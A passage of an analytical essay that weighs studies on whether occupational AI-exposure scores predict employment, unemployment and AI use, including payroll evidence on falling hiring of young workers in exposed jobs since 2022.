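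Countries with more jobs at risk, however, did not have slower employment growth, even after the researchers allowed for differences in wealth, taxes and labour market policy. Productivity seemed to grow faster in the higher-risk countries, so the OECD suggests that automation may have lowered prices and raised demand, which would have offset the lost jobs. A modest effect would be hard to detect among 21 countries that were recovering from a financial crisis at different speeds. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the shares of jobs at risk in Slovakia (33%) and Norway (6%) as forecasts of national job losses.

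Handel's review for BLS covers 27 US occupations that widely cited works had named as examples of jobs that robots and AI would take. Total employment in them grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6% for all jobs. It grew by 13.9% in the ten occupations that earlier computers had probably not affected much, such as truck driving and cleaning, and by 2.7% in the other 17.

Some of these occupations also have high probabilities from Frey and Osborne:

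| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in jobs, 1999–2009 | Change in jobs, 2008–2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −37% | −51% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | +9% | +3% |
| Retail salespersons | 0.92 | +13% | +0.5% |

Telemarketing employment fell by half, but it had already fallen by more than a third in the previous decade. Employment of computer programmers likewise fell by 30% and then by 41%. Employment of interpreters and translators, whose work machine translation was expected to take over, rose by 49%.

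Handel also calculated that for jobs to fall by 47% over 20 years, employment would have to shrink by about a quarter every decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank that fast, and they had held 9% of jobs in 1999. This is evidence against the popular reading of the 47% as a forecast of job losses, but not against the estimate of what machines could do. The data end before language models came into wide use.

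### Which scores predict unemployment

Growing employment can hide job losses, because a firm may dismiss some workers and hire others with different skills. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, used records from US unemployment insurance offices instead. For each broad occupation group, state and month from 2010 to 2020, they calculated:

unemployment risk = U / (U + E)

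U is the number of people from that occupation who receive unemployment benefits, and E is the number who work in it.

They then compared a dozen scores, including those of Frey and Osborne, Arntz and colleagues, Felten and colleagues, and Eloundou and colleagues. Most scores had little in common. On average, one score explained 11% of the variation in another, and some pairs ranked occupations in opposite directions. Murugan and colleagues found a much closer match between the Eloundou and ILO–NASK scores, with a correlation of 0.95, but those two both measure exposure to generative AI, while the dozen also cover routine work, robots and software patents.

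No single score predicted unemployment well. The best one, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7% of the variation, and Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%. A regression that combined all the scores explained 29.8%. Education, skills, state, year and season alone explained 57.4%, and adding the scores raised this to 75.5%. Frank and colleagues interpret the increase as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment.

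That interpretation seems too strong. The data divide workers into only about 22 occupation groups, and the scores describe fixed features of those groups. With a dozen such scores, a regression can identify which groups usually have high unemployment, such as construction workers, without explaining why. Testing the model on held-out observations would not solve this if the same groups also appeared in the training data.

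The direction of the effects is another reason for doubt. In the full model, which includes all the scores, higher exposure to robots is associated with higher unemployment, but higher Frey and Osborne probabilities and higher Eloundou scores are associated with lower unemployment. The Eloundou score measures exposure to language models, which hardly anyone used at work between 2010 and 2020, so its association with unemployment must come from other features of the jobs.

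The study better supports a narrower conclusion, that researchers who rely on one score may get a result they would not get with another.

### Exposure and the use of AI

Exposure scores should be better at predicting where people use AI than where they lose jobs, because fewer steps separate exposure from use. Murugan and colleagues compared their national averages with three measures of use: Claude use per working-age person, countries' rank in ChatGPT messages per person, and the share of working-age people who use any of the main generative AI tools.

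A rise of 0.10 in average exposure, roughly the gap between India and the United States, goes with 12 times as much Claude use per person. It also goes with an increase of about 20 percentage points in the share of people who use generative AI. But two ordinary statistics predict use about as well. The table gives the share of the variation between countries that each set of predictors explains (R²):

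| Predictors | Claude (114 countries) | ChatGPT rank (88 countries) | Any generative AI (106 countries) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI exposure | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| White-collar share | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Income per person | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| White-collar share and income | 0.863 | 0.908 | 0.670 |
| All three | 0.863 | 0.909 | 0.671 |

The white-collar share alone does slightly better than exposure on all three measures. Exposure adds at most 0.001 once that share and national income are known. This is expected because national averages built on fixed scores mostly reflect the share of people who work in offices.

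The test therefore supports the idea that people use AI more where office work is more common, but it cannot show whether the scores for particular occupations are right. The three measures also include use outside work, and income affects whether people can afford devices and subscriptions.

Comparing occupations within a country is a more direct test. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT use is about three times as common in the occupations it considers most at risk of automation as in the workforce as a whole. In the Claude records, 97% of observed tasks had been counted as exposed in 2023. Together, these findings are reasonable evidence that exposure scores predict where people will use language models, although both come from companies that sell the models.

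### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups using GPT-4's exposure ratings from 2023. Those ratings predate most of the employment data, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the results.

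Employment at the ADP firms shows no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, it grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed group. This growth is hard to reconcile with Dominski and Lee's 2025 study, which used their own exposure index and a national household survey. According to Lund and colleagues, the study found that a 10-point rise in exposure went with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points over about two years. If an effect that large applied to the ADP firms, it should be obvious in their totals.

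Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups of jobs and risen by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (1 − 0.89/1.10). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers have no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little.

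The researchers also looked at how people use Claude in each occupation. Young people's employment fell more in occupations where users mainly hand tasks over to the model, with no similar fall where users mainly treat it as a helper. The Eloundou scores, by design, don't distinguish between these uses, so usage records may be a better guide to employment than exposure alone.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. They say they have not shown that AI caused this pattern. Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because exposed jobs usually need a degree. When they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points, with a wide margin of error.

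If AI mainly replaces skills people learn at college, this correction removes part of AI's real effect. If graduates faced other problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, corrected figure is more accurate. Exposed occupations with few graduates also lost young workers, so education is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

ADP's clients may not represent the country, since the sample has too many large firms and highly exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a gap of 5.5 points to a small gap in the other direction. The survey probably gives a better estimate of the national effect up to 2024, but it cannot show whether the gap has widened since then,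 as it has in the payroll data.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, first released in January 2026, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) question whether language models started the decline. They used the same kind of unemployment insurance records, through October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than others. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and unemployment risk in exposed jobs then levelled off.

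The timing matches the rise in US interest rates, which began in March 2022. When the researchers left interest rates out of their model, exposure seemed to have a large effect on unemployment after ChatGPT's release. When they let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate, the release made almost no further difference. Researchers who only compare exposed jobs before and after November 2022 could therefore attribute the effects of higher interest rates to AI.

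However, unemployment claims are a poor test of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. Someone who leaves college and never gets a first job usually cannot claim benefits, so a fall in hiring can leave claims unchanged. The second part of the study therefore follows about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 or later entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the difference appeared before ChatGPT was released.

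In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom and were complete by late 2022, while the other 17 came afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a mere correction would have stopped after the first 13 points.

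The LinkedIn results weaken that argument. If firms were already hiring fewer graduates for exposed jobs in 2021 and 2022, total employment of young people would keep falling for some time, because it changes more slowly than hiring. But a slowdown from 2022 does not easily explain why the gap was still widening in 2026, after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. The LinkedIn job records end in December 2024, so they cannot show what has happened since. Most plausibly, something other than AI began the decline, and AI may have prolonged it.

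Frank and colleagues give two more reasons not to treat ChatGPT's release as a clean dividing line. Models were already improving before the release and improved faster afterwards, so November 2022 marks a jump in public attention more than in what AI could do. Employers may also cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do later. The evidence for the second reason is weak, because employers in the experiment they cite did not change their hiring plans after learning that AI could do more than they had thought.

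Third, the study found that, after ChatGPT's release, graduates got their first jobs sooner if their courses had covered more of the skills that language models have. Those who entered highly exposed occupations also earned more. These findings go against the simplest view of exposure, that it hurts workers.

### Results from other countries

Findings from outside the United States seem to conflict. Frank and colleagues report that researchers linked surveys of workers in Denmark to official records and found almost universal chatbot use in workplaces that supported it, but no measurable effect on earnings. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports that hiring of young people into exposed jobs has fallen in the United Kingdom since 2022, much as it has in the United States.

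France's central bank reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young people in Canada had more trouble getting jobs with little exposure to AI, too.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different outcomes. The Danish result concerns earnings, and the American payroll data also show little change in pay. The French pattern closely resembles the American one, with less hiring of young people and stable employment overall. Only the Canadian result clearly conflicts with the American one, and even there both studies find that hiring of young people fell but differ on why.

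The crosswalks used to convert scores between occupational classifications also affect the results. The Danish researchers, Humlum and Vestergaard, used the Eloundou scores to choose which occupations to follow. Lund and colleagues point out that they could include only occupations with a clean match between the American and international codes. A British study by Serôdio had to convert the scores to the United Kingdom's classification. Bad matches put some exposed workers in the unexposed group and some unexposed workers in the exposed group, which usually makes the difference between the groups look smaller. A weak result outside the United States may therefore come partly from the conversion.

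Differences between labour markets could still explain some of the variation. Where dismissing permanent staff is expensive, firms that expect to need fewer people have more reason to stop hiring. But two American sources gave gaps of 13.2 and 2.2 points for the same years, age group and exposure scores. Because the choice of data makes that much difference within one country, the existing studies cannot show that AI has affected Danish or Canadian workers differently from American ones. Showing that would require comparing the same outcome in each country, using the same age groups, exposure scores and dates.

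### What a fair test needs

BLS warns that its exposure categories do not forecast employment, wages, productivity, AI adoption or the replacement of workers. If that is right, changes in employment in exposed jobs neither confirm nor refute the scores. An estimate can be tested only if it comes with a prediction of what will happen, to whom and by when. "47% of jobs are at risk" lacks these details, so it could not turn out to be false. A testable prediction would be that employment of people under 26 will grow more slowly in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth by 2030.

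Researchers should also finalize the scores before they see the outcomes. The 2023 ratings meet this condition in the payroll study, but several of the scores combined by Frank, Ahn and Moro do not, because they came out near the end of the period they were supposed to predict, or after it.

Exposure scores should also be tested against simpler predictors. Murugan and colleagues did this for AI use across countries and found that exposure added almost no predictive power beyond white-collar share and income. The fall in the young workers' gap from 18 to 9 points suggests that employment studies need a similar comparison with education.

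Testing an exposure score also requires data on which firms use AI. If exposed jobs do not decline, the score may be wrong, or firms may not have adopted the technology yet. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not would help separate these explanations, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that adopters may already differ from other firms. For instance, a growing firm might both buy AI and hire more people.

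Defenders reply that exposure scores were never meant to pass tests like these. OpenAI describes its four categories of jobs as "a map of where different kinds of change may emerge first", and Lund and colleagues call exposure scores signals rather than forecasts. People do use language models more in exposed occupations, which supports this view. The scores also help researchers decide where to look. Without them, the payroll study would have found only that young people's employment was roughly flat, and would have missed the difference between more and less exposed jobs.

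The reply's weakness is that "change" can mean almost anything. If the estimates count as correct whether an occupation grows, shrinks or takes on new tasks, almost no outcome could prove them wrong.

OpenAI's categories avoid part of this problem because they predict different kinds of change. Employment should eventually grow more slowly in the 18% of jobs with high automation risk than in the 12% that OpenAI expects could grow. Since early 2024, however, unemployment has risen more in some less exposed occupations than in those with the highest risk. OpenAI says the effects may appear first in hiring, pay or the mix of tasks. The payroll data on young workers are consistent with this, but OpenAI does not say by when the effects should also appear in unemployment.
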